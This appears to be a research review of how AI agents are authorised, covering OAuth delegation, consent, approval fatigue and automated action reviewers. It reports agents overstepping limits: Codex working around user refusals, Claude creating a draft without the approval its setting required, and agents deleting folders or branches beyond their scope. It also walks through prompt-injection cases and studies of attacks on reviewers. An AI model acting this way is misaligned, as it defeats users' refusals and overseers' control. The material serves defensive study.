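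Even in these settings, South reports that services often log an agent's action exactly as they would log the user's own. The standards could prevent this because a token can name both the agent and the user, but only if the service reads and records both names. Early versions of MCP had a related weakness because any program could register itself as a client without a link to a real developer or company. A service could therefore know a client's identifier without knowing who was responsible for it.

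The standards cover much less once an agent leaves the trust domain. Suppose a financial assistant collects data from Ruth's bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. No single login system covers all three, so the investment platform needs a way to verify a permission that Ruth gave through her bank. Under an IETF draft on identity chaining, the assistant exchanges its token at the first domain's server for a signed grant, then presents the grant to the second domain's server. The second server issues its own token only if it trusts the first.

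OAuth also assumes that an agent acts for one person. South gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a company chat channel. The agent can read salary data because the officer can, so it may reveal salaries to everyone in the channel. Preventing this would require limiting the agent to data that everyone in the channel is allowed to see, and there is no standard way to do that.

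Browser agents bypass this system because they click through pages made for people and never present a token that identifies them. A proposed standard, Web Bot Auth, would have agents sign their web requests so that a site could verify which company's platform they came from. The signature would not identify the user or show what the user had permitted.

### When one agent hires another

Suppose Ruth's assistant passes her receipts to a bookkeeping agent run by another company, which passes the handwritten ones to a third agent that reads handwriting. Let A₀ be everything Ruth may do with her mailbox, A₁ what she granted the assistant, A₂ what the assistant passed to the bookkeeping agent, and A₃ what the handwriting agent received. Each set of permissions should lie within the one before:

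A₃ ⊆ A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀

If A₂ could include a permission missing from A₁, the assistant could get around any of Ruth's limits by delegating to a helper. Least privilege applies to helpers too, so a handwriting agent that follows an instruction injected into a receipt can reach only a few images. A helper's token also should not outlast the token it came from.

Spending limits need an extra safeguard. If the assistant may spend £200 and allows two helpers to spend £200 each, neither helper exceeds the assistant's limit, but together they could spend £400. Some part of the system has to track the total spent.

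South describes two ways to narrow permissions along a chain of agents. With token exchange, each agent requests a narrower token for its helper from an authorization server. This keeps control in one place, but every step has to wait for the server. The standard leaves the amount of narrowing to the server's policy. The other way is to use a token that its holder can restrict without contacting anyone, such as a macaroon. Adding a restriction to a macaroon replaces its signature with a new one, computed from the old signature and the restriction. The computation is one-way, so a helper that receives the narrower token cannot recover the old signature and remove the restriction.

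Agents from different companies may also describe permissions differently, which makes it harder to check that one set of permissions falls within another. South and colleagues suggest that the second agent reply with a structured interpretation of what it may do. For example, an accounting agent might answer a project agent's plain-language request with "read-only access" to one set of transactions and two named columns. The user or the first agent can approve that interpretation before any work starts.

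If nobody records the chain, Ruth may be unable to find out which agent misused her receipts. If each agent forwards the assistant's token to the next, the mail provider's log shows the assistant reading everything, and Ruth will probably blame the assistant if a receipt turns up for sale online. The forwarded token also gives each agent all the assistant's permissions. Kasselman and colleagues say tools should not forward the tokens they receive, and recommend transaction tokens for calls within one service. A transaction token applies to a single operation with fixed details, such as an amount, so a thief cannot reuse it for a larger payment.

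Token exchange can record the chain of agents by nesting one "act" field inside another. The outermost field identifies the current agent, and the innermost identifies the first. However, Jones and colleagues specify that a service must ignore the earlier agents when it decides whether to allow access. If Ruth's mail provider distrusts the bookkeeping company, it can see the company's name in the handwriting agent's token, but the standard doesn't let it refuse the request for that reason. The authorization server can refuse earlier, when the agents ask for the exchange. The record is therefore mostly useful for later investigations.

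Withdrawing permission from a chain of agents is harder than granting it. Token exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling the assistant's token does not by itself cancel the bookkeeping agent's. Tokens that agents narrow themselves are even harder to cancel, because no server has a list of them. South suggests limiting the number of operations each token allows, which would limit what a helper can do before the cancellation reaches it.

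### Standards and drafts

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and it lapses after six months unless someone updates it. A working group may adopt and develop a draft, and the IETF eventually publishes some of these drafts as standards. Flanagan (2026) cautions in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that discussion in the OAuth working group does not make a proposal a standard.

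OAuth 2.0 and token exchange, which apply to software in general, have completed the IETF's standards process, but its work on AI agents is still in draft. By September 2026, the working group on identity for software workloads, known as WIMSE, had adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft, which it continues under a new name, AIMS. The draft mostly explains how to combine existing standards. The IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* lists another adopted draft, on transaction tokens.

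Other proposals, including Campbell's, come from individuals and have no formal standing. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the lack of a consistent way to name an agent across different kinds of token. For instance, Kasselman and colleagues put the agent's name in a field for the client application, while token exchange puts it in the "act" field, so a service that checks only one of these fields may miss it. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions to carry evidence of the user's consent through a chain of agents.

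Flanagan (2026) points out in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* that two unrelated proposals are called AAuth. One, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. The other, by Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible demonstration project. The project would adapt existing standards and let people trace an action to the agent and then to the person who delegated the authority, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The outline drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a November conference session,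 *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST was still planning the project then.

### A valid token for an unwanted action

Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, objects that an identity system for agents will tell a website who is making a request, but not whether to allow it. The theft of Ruth's tax documents supports the objection. A delegation token would have correctly named Ruth, her assistant, the mail service and the permission to send. But those details were all set before the stranger's email arrived, so they could not show that the purpose of sending the documents came from the stranger. Similarly, the Instagram support assistant did belong to Meta, so proof of its identity would not have protected any of the accounts.

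Kasselman and colleagues want the agent to have the authorization server ask Ruth directly, for instance through a notification on her phone, and then issue a grant that the service can verify. They do not count her click on a permission prompt as authorization, because the service cannot verify it. The grant would show that she approved the request, but not that she had read it carefully.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol applies a similar idea to shopping. Ruth signs one record of what she asked for and another of the specific purchase, so a seller can compare the two. If she authorises a task in advance, the agent can create the second record itself when the purchase meets her conditions. The protection then depends on how precisely she stated those conditions. "A train ticket to Leeds on Friday for under £60" leaves much less room for error than "whatever I need for the trip".

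All of these designs still need someone or something to turn Ruth's request into a list of permissions. Kasselman and colleagues explicitly leave that step out of their draft. Reyzelman's objection is therefore right about what identity can prove, but a provider still needs identity to cut off only the assistant and to tell its deletions from Ruth's.

### What traceability reveals about the user

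Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks how identifying agents affects the people they act for. If an assistant works for only one person, its identifier is in effect that person's identifier. Suppose Ruth's assistant compares prices at a pharmacy, looks up a divorce lawyer and checks the rent on a smaller flat. If it presents the same identifier at each site, the sites can combine their records and infer a good deal about her life. They would have had less information to link the visits if she had made them herself without logging in.

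The identity provider may learn even more, because a provider that handles every login can follow an agent from one service to the next. South and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own design. Giving the agent a different pseudonym at each service prevents the services from matching their records by identifier, but the provider can still match them.

Verifiable credentials reduce the provider's role. They are signed statements that Ruth or her agent can hold and show directly to a service, revealing only the facts the service needs. With more advanced cryptography, an agent could prove that it has permission to read a medical file without revealing which agent it is. South and colleagues note that developers would have to rebuild functions that OpenID Connect already provides, such as renewing and revoking tokens.

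Privacy also conflicts with the need to investigate. Kasselman and colleagues want services to put as little personal information as possible in tokens and to log an identifier or hash instead of the full token. They also require tamper-evident logs and recommend that operators be able to reconstruct everything an agent did across several services. If Ruth's assistant uses a different pseudonym at each service, an investigator needs someone who can link the pseudonyms, and whoever can link them can also track Ruth.

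## Do people read what they approve?

When Ruth clicks "Allow", the software runs the action whether or not she read the request. Whether her click also expresses consent depends on what she knew at the time.

### When a click counts as consent

The philosophy paper *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that consent is valid only if people understand that they are giving it, how to give or refuse it, and what they are being asked to consent to. The paper sets this bar low because nobody knows everything about an act they agree to. In one example, a doctor who is an artist in her spare time asks a patient, "May I draw your blood?" He thinks she wants to sketch it and says yes, so he has not given her permission to use a needle.

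If Ruth allows a line of code when she can't tell what it will do, she is in much the same position as this patient. To consent, she also has to notice that the box on her screen is a request and have a real chance to refuse. European data protection law has a similar standard, which National Law Review's *EDPB issues updated consent guidelines while German Federal Supreme Court follows* summarises as "freely given, specific, informed, and unambiguous". If Ruth can refuse only by abandoning the whole task, her click is weak evidence that she agreed.

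The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes a dispute about patients who neglect a simple explanation. Some philosophers hold that consent requires only a fair opportunity to make an informed choice, whether or not the person uses it. A developer might likewise argue that a user who ignores a clear prompt is solely responsible for the result. Even on that view, the developer has to give Ruth that opportunity by making requests she can understand and keeping them few enough that she can read each one.

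### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of whether people notice a dangerous request among ordinary ones. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with a coding agent in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

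Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, its automatic reviewer, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

| | Automatic reviewer blocked | Automatic reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline in attention when people face many permission prompts is called approval fatigue. The automatic reviewer's refusal rate did not change with the length of the session.

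Approval fatigue within a session can't be the whole explanation, since about five in six testers approved the command even early on. They may have brought the habit from previous work or not understood the command. Each tester also saw only one dangerous prompt, so the decline is a comparison between different people. If careful testers worked more slowly and reached fewer prompts, the decline is partly due to fewer of them remaining after the fiftieth prompt.

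The test environment probably lowered the refusal rate. The testers were not working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a file was deleted, and they could reasonably assume that the study would not let them do real damage. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The 13.6% refusal rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers would refuse a command that could damage their own company's database. The comparison with the automatic reviewer is also weak, because the test environment would not have made the software less careful.

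Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published when it made auto mode the default. Willison found it easy to believe that people stop paying attention to constant requests, but pointed out that the reviewer still missed 11% of the commands.

### Approval in everyday use

Anthropic also reported that people using its coding agent, Claude Code, in their own work approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because an attentive user would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that most probably are.

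However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than individual commands. That is plausible, but users can also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, and they seldom have such a preference about routine commands like listing the files in a folder.

Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one allow rule, which lets matching shell commands run without a prompt. Most had rules broad enough to run any code: 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts a general-purpose interpreter such as Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off. In those sessions, the agent never asks for approval, so the user never makes a later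 click that could count as consent to a particular action.

Some users switch off the prompts and seem to supervise by watching the agent and stepping in instead. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study, which found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users. Stepping in works when the agent makes a bad edit that the user can reverse, but not when it has already sent an email.

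### Phones and browsers

People clicked through permission requests long before AI agents existed. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues review some of the earlier research in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that few Android users paid attention to the permissions an app listed at installation, or understood them. In 2010, Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell found that people tend to accept consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs look like familiar boilerplate. European regulators call this "click fatigue" and warned in 2018 guidance that people may stop reading consent questions, according to Global Compliance News' *EDPB publishes updated guidelines on consent under the GDPR* (2020).

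Warnings can still work. A large field study of browser warnings, which Devdatta Akhawe and Felt published in 2013, found that their effectiveness depended strongly on their design. But an agent's prompts are harder to design well than a phone's. A phone app asks for access to something familiar, such as the camera or the contact list, while a coding agent asks to run a command it has just composed. The user has to judge both what the command will do and whether the task needs it.

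### What a short command can hide

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from the issue trackers where developers report software faults. The reports included 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. Missing or inadequate user review was a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80, the user had set actions to run without a prompt. In 31, the user saw a prompt that did not show what the command would do to the files. Some reports involved both.

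These figures show that approval fails in at least two ways, and that asking for it less often would address only one of them. They cannot show how often it fails, because people rarely file a report when a prompt works.

One report involved a prompt to approve the command "python3 setup.py", which runs whatever instructions the file setup.py contains. The file might install a program, or it might delete the user's documents and upload their passwords, and the prompt would look the same in both cases. Someone who approves the command authorises code they have not seen, which the agent may have written a minute earlier.

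An ordinary build command can hide just as much. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, an agent runs "cargo build" to compile a project that depends on a malicious outside package. The package's build script reads the user's private login key, though the command doesn't mention the key.

Allow rules make the problem worse because they match the text of a command, not its effect. A rule that permits every command beginning with "python" permits anything a Python program can do. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asks to replace one word in one file and offers to stop asking about "sed -i" commands. A user who accepts the offer to save time on that edit also lets Codex use "sed -i" to rewrite any file the user can change, without asking again.

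In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe how the automatic reviewer in the coding tool Cursor can open a script before deciding whether to let the command run it. A person could do the same, but would have to leave the prompt, find the file and understand the code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of existing products, found that most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line.

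### Better information, at a price

If poor information is part of the problem, people should make better decisions when the prompt explains more. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can tell that sending it would violate the user's instruction.

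Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
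| The same facts, plus a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests with the short description. Fatigue is unlikely to explain this, because each volunteer made only 12 decisions. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of stating the combined effect is less certain, because the statistical range for the difference between the last two prompts includes zero.

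The volunteers also had an advantage over ordinary users, because judging requests was their only job and half the requests were unsafe. Someone trying to finish a project, who might see one dangerous request in a thousand, will probably be less alert.

Decisions took about 17 seconds longer with the fullest prompt than with the short description. A developer who answers 100 prompts a day would spend about 28 more minutes on them, and many developers would presumably respond by writing more allow rules. Informative prompts are therefore practical only if the agent asks much less often.

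More information can also make people more confident without improving their judgement. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Developers who redesign an approval prompt should therefore measure how many bad requests people refuse, rather than rely on how well informed people feel.

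### What developers look at

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Some said they look only for particular details, with 31.8% checking which file the request names and 25.2% focusing on the command or title.

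About three-quarters of the practitioners (76.6%) look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Nearly all (98.1%) are more willing to grant read-only access. This is a sensible way to prevent accidental deletion, but reading can also do harm. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, leaked secrets accounted for 17% of the harmful operations, and restoring a backup does not undo a leak. Most of the practitioners (61.7%) said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

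Salerno and colleagues also found that 82.2% of survey respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The testers in Anthropic's experiment worked in that kind of setting, so they may have granted permission more readily than they would have elsewhere.

These answers are self-reported, and people may misjudge their own attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. Participants often missed the defect while feeling highly confident, and many had run checks that could not have revealed it. The 47.7% who say they read requests carefully may believe it and still miss a dangerous one.

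Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't reliably review its actions with the same care. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. A developer may check every line of a finished program without noticing that the agent read a password file while writing it, because reading a file leaves no trace in the code.

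Warning people about the dangers may not help much either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Awareness probably does not cause carelessness. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts, although the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Still, the result does not support the idea that better-informed users will approve more carefully.

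### Why repeated approval is not a preference

Salerno and colleagues caution against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. A third of the people they surveyed said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests began to look alike, and another often approved without much thought when rushing to deliver something. This is a problem for assistants that learn from earlier answers in order to prompt less. If Ruth's assistant stopped asking before it sent emails because she had approved 20 such requests, it could mistake tiredness for agreement and make the permission permanent.

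The earlier approvals may also have covered something different. Ruth's 20 emails may all have been replies to people she knows, so her approval of them would be no evidence that she would let the assistant write to a stranger. Automatic reviewers can also misjudge what an earlier approval covers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that when the reviewer let a dangerous action through, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that something the user had said or approved earlier covered the action.

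Refusals are ambiguous too. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from Codex while debugging in a mode where it was supposed to ask permission. Codex eventually stopped asking and continued with a different method. The interviewee thought it had worked around the refusals and couldn't tell whether the new method respected them.

An agent that looks for another method after a refusal is often doing what the user wants. If Ruth won't let her assistant open her tax folder to find her accountant's address, she would be glad for it to look in her contacts instead. But if she won't let it email her tax documents to a mortgage broker because she doesn't want the broker to have them at all, the assistant would defeat the purpose of her refusal by sharing them through an online folder, even though it sent no email.

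The usual "Deny" button does not distinguish between these two meanings. When Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocks an action, it tells the agent to find a safer path and not try to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user. This limits how long an agent can keep trying, but the agent still has to work out what the refusal was meant to rule out. Salerno and colleagues want tools to let users state this, so that someone could refuse either a single request to read a password file or every method that would need the password.

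## Should the user, a written rule or a second model decide what an agent may do?

People who face many permission prompts stop reading them closely, so developers have looked for other ways to decide what an agent may do. The user can write rules before the work starts, or a second model can check each action before it runs. Many products combine these methods, and users can't always tell from a setting's name which one applies.

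### From a sentence to an enforced rule

Michael and Roesner examined 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents in the spring and early summer of 2026. They distinguished how a user states a policy, how the system turns it into an internal rule, and how the system enforces that rule.

| Step | Main options |
|---|---|
| Stating the policy | Plain language, a choice such as "always" or "never", labels for private and public data, or program code |
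| Turning it into an internal rule | Use it exactly as written, translate it with fixed code, have a model translate it, or have a model predict it from the user's request and past choices |
| Enforcing the rule | Fixed code, a prompt to the user, a model that judges each action, or nothing beyond the agent's own compliance |

Sharma and Grossman's *AC4A* (2026) includes all of these steps. A user writes a sentence granting access to the calendar for July. A model converts it into a formal permission, which the user can review and change before it takes effect. From then on, a function that the calendar application provides compares each request with the permission.

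Each step can fail even if the others work. Ruth might grant access for July when her trip runs into August. The model might translate "see my schedule" into permission to change it, and she might miss the error. If a model also enforces the rule, it might make an exception she never intended.

Michael and Roesner checked 21 proposals for low user effort, formal rules that software can analyse, and deterministic enforcement, which gives the same answer every time. Twelve kept effort low. Of those, five also had deterministic enforcement and two had formal rules, but none had all three. *AC4A* came close, but it does not fully define its formal language, and the application's enforcement function may itself use a model. PRUDENTIA also came close, but it relies on users to make exceptions to its default rules, which takes considerable effort.

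The commercial agents mostly either asked the user often or let a model decide. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action its permissions covered, and users could not approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely. Codex let users switch an automatic reviewer on or off, but only for all tools at once.

The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", Claude still created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the call as needing no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behavior at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. The draft was harmless, and the researchers had asked for an email.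 But a user who chose that setting to review every request could prevent unapproved calls only by blocking the tool.

### How Claude Code's reviewer decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* first presented this as a safer option for developers who would otherwise turn off all permission checks. It also warned that the reviewer might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on most plans, so it now also replaces permission prompts for people who had been answering them.

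An action passes through several checks:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that only read files, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can usually undo. The user's own narrow allow rules still apply, but auto mode suspends broad ones, such as a rule allowing any Python program.
2. Other actions, including most shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewer. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to lean towards blocking.
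3. If the quick answer is to block, the reviewer considers the same material again, this time reasoning at length.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. Repeated blocks return the decision to the user or, if the agent is running unattended, stop the program.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into approving something, and the tool results because they may contain injected instructions. Without them, the reviewer can't always tell where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Anthropic also tried showing the reviewer only the tool calls.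 That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

The reviewer's instructions say it must treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If a developer asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a project) and the agent starts deleting them from the shared server, the reviewer should block the deletion, because the developer may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The reviewer can approve most risky actions if the user clearly asks for them. However, Anthropic designed it never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even on request. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add other actions that the reviewer must never approve.

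Anthropic measured what the longer second check gains and loses:

| Actions tested | Error measured | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of dangerous overreach | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

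The second check makes the system much less annoying but lets more dangerous actions through. An agent taking 200 ordinary actions would be needlessly blocked about 17 times at an 8.5% error rate, and about once at 0.4%. The 17% miss rate for dangerous actions is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%.

### The reviewer in use and under attack

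Anthropic also compared real auto mode and manual approval sessions from May and June 2026, using sessions that its safety systems had flagged from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm, about as serious as deleting records from a live company database, occurred without an explicit request in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged manual approval sessions.

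The gap held at every level of severity, but developers were not randomly assigned to a mode, and those who chose auto mode may have worked on different projects or written clearer instructions. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, its figure would look better without any gain in safety.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that the reviewer had missed. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The reviewer's miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%.

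These figures include attacks that Anthropic had seen, but the improvement carried over to a separate set that Apollo had held back. On that set, the improved reviewer caught about half the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary use is probably different.

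### Letting people write the rules

Rules that a user writes beforehand might reduce the need for constant prompts without relying on a model's guesses. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people in the US who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

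Participants in the first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let eight actions run and referred the other ten to the participant. Participants in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approved each action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
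| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when participants saw a prompt | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than those with automated review. The 14.5-point difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan had added participants to the rules group after the original random assignment, but the differences were larger among the 94 people in the original sample, at 25 and 19 points.

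The rules seldom settled whether an agent could act. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make those decisions later. In the rules group, 148 overreach actions went ahead, and participants had personally approved 133 of them. The few firm rules worked as written. "Never" blocked all 31 overreach actions it covered, but it also blocked 11 necessary ones.

The experiment can't show why people approved more overreach after writing rules. Part of the reason may be that the most cautious participants had chosen "never", so those actions were refused automatically and they didn't see the prompts. That can't explain the lower overall blocking rate, which includes automatic refusals. Participants' earlier preferences were also a weak guide to their decisions, as they approved 24 of 56 overreach actions that they had said beforehand the assistant should never take.

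Not every approval was a mistake. When the assistant asked to call the airport and confirm a flight, nine in ten people who saw the request approved it, although the task did not include a call. They may have found the call useful, and once they had approved it, the assistant had their permission. Yan's blocking rate measures how closely the assistant kept to the original request, which is not quite the same as whether users got what they wanted.

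Broad categories also made it hard for people to commit to a fixed rule. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the airport ride that the task required. Every action in the private information category was overreach, so a "never" rule there would not have blocked anything the task required. But 23 of 35 people chose "ask" for that category, since they couldn't know what would come up.

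In a real product, software would also have to work out which rule covers each tool. Yan built a model-based classifier for this and tested it on 120 tools that people had labelled. In simulations of "never" rules, the classifier failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Yan concluded that the classifier was not reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

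### Reusing and predicting a user's answers

A narrower rule is easier to commit to. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, describe ConLeash, software that turns each approval into a rule with limits. It describes every tool call by where its input comes from, where its output goes, how sensitive the data is, and what effects the call has:

φ = ⟨input, output, sensitivity, effects⟩

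If Ruth has approved a boundary φ′, a new call runs without a prompt when φ ⊑ φ′, meaning it goes no further than φ′ in any of the four respects. For example, if she lets her assistant send files from her invoices folder to her accountant, next month's invoice goes out without a prompt, but a file from her tax folder or a new recipient triggers one. An ordinary "always allow" for the email tool would allow all three without a prompt.

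Li and colleagues had 16 people try both kinds of prompt. Participants chose a limited "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% for the unlimited version. ConLeash let 41.9% of tool calls through based on earlier approvals. It also correctly enforced 45 of the 48 absolute rules that participants wrote in plain language, but failed on vague ones, such as "don't touch my photos".

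The researchers then replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers, in which agents had crossed the limits of earlier approvals 291 times. ConLeash detected 95.5% of the crossings, compared with 2.1% for auto mode. In one case, an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another, and auto mode allowed the deletion as a local file operation.

Auto mode's low score is limited evidence against it, because Li and colleagues counted crossings by ConLeash's own definition. They acknowledge that auto mode is meant to look for dangerous operations, not to track the scope of earlier approvals, so many crossings may have been harmless. But a system that checks only for danger can miss an ordinary action that the user never agreed to. ConLeash can also make mistakes, because a model assigns the four descriptions that its fixed code compares. And when a call crosses a boundary, ConLeash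 has to ask the user, who may approve it as readily as Yan's participants did.

A model can also predict the user's answer. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an imagined assistant could share with various tools. Their predictor combined each person's earlier answers with those of people who had answered similarly. It was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% on the quarter of requests where its confidence was highest. It granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused.

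The test covered only "always share" and "never share" answers, leaving out cases where people wanted to be asked again. People had agreed to share in 69% of the remaining cases, so approving every request would have been 69% accurate. With no history of a user's decisions, the predictor was 66.9% accurate, but it did reject many of the requests people didn't want. With the user's answers to one to four earlier queries, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

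Accurate prediction can also reproduce people's mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they shared it 78.2% of the time. A predictor that learns from such answers will overshare too.

*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) compared six designs for involving users in permission decisions across three scenarios. User input significantly improved privacy and security, and help from a model could reduce the mental effort, but no design was best in every situation. The users were simulated, so the results can show how the designs perform under assumed behaviour such as fatigue, but not how real people would behave.

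### Why people did badly in one study and better in another

In Anthropic's tester study, people refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, far fewer than the automatic reviewer. Yan's participants refused 59.6% of overreach when they approved each action, slightly more than the group with automated review. The studies differed in several ways:

| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's participants |
|---|---|---|
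| Number of prompts | Varied, sometimes more than 50 | 18, or about 10 |
| Requests they should have questioned | One per session | Seven of the 18 actions |
| Wording | A command | A plain sentence naming the data, recipient or amount |
| Background | Professional testers | No work in software |
| Final decision under automated review | The model's | The participant's, for everything the model queried |

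"Automated review" meant different things in the two studies. Yan's reviewer could only allow an action or refer it to the participant, and it referred all seven overreach actions. If it had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 necessary actions. Participants approved nearly half the overreach referred to them, so Yan's result is not evidence that people judge better than a model.

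The number of prompts explains little of the gap in refusals. The testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session, and Yan's participants did no better with 10 prompts than with 18.

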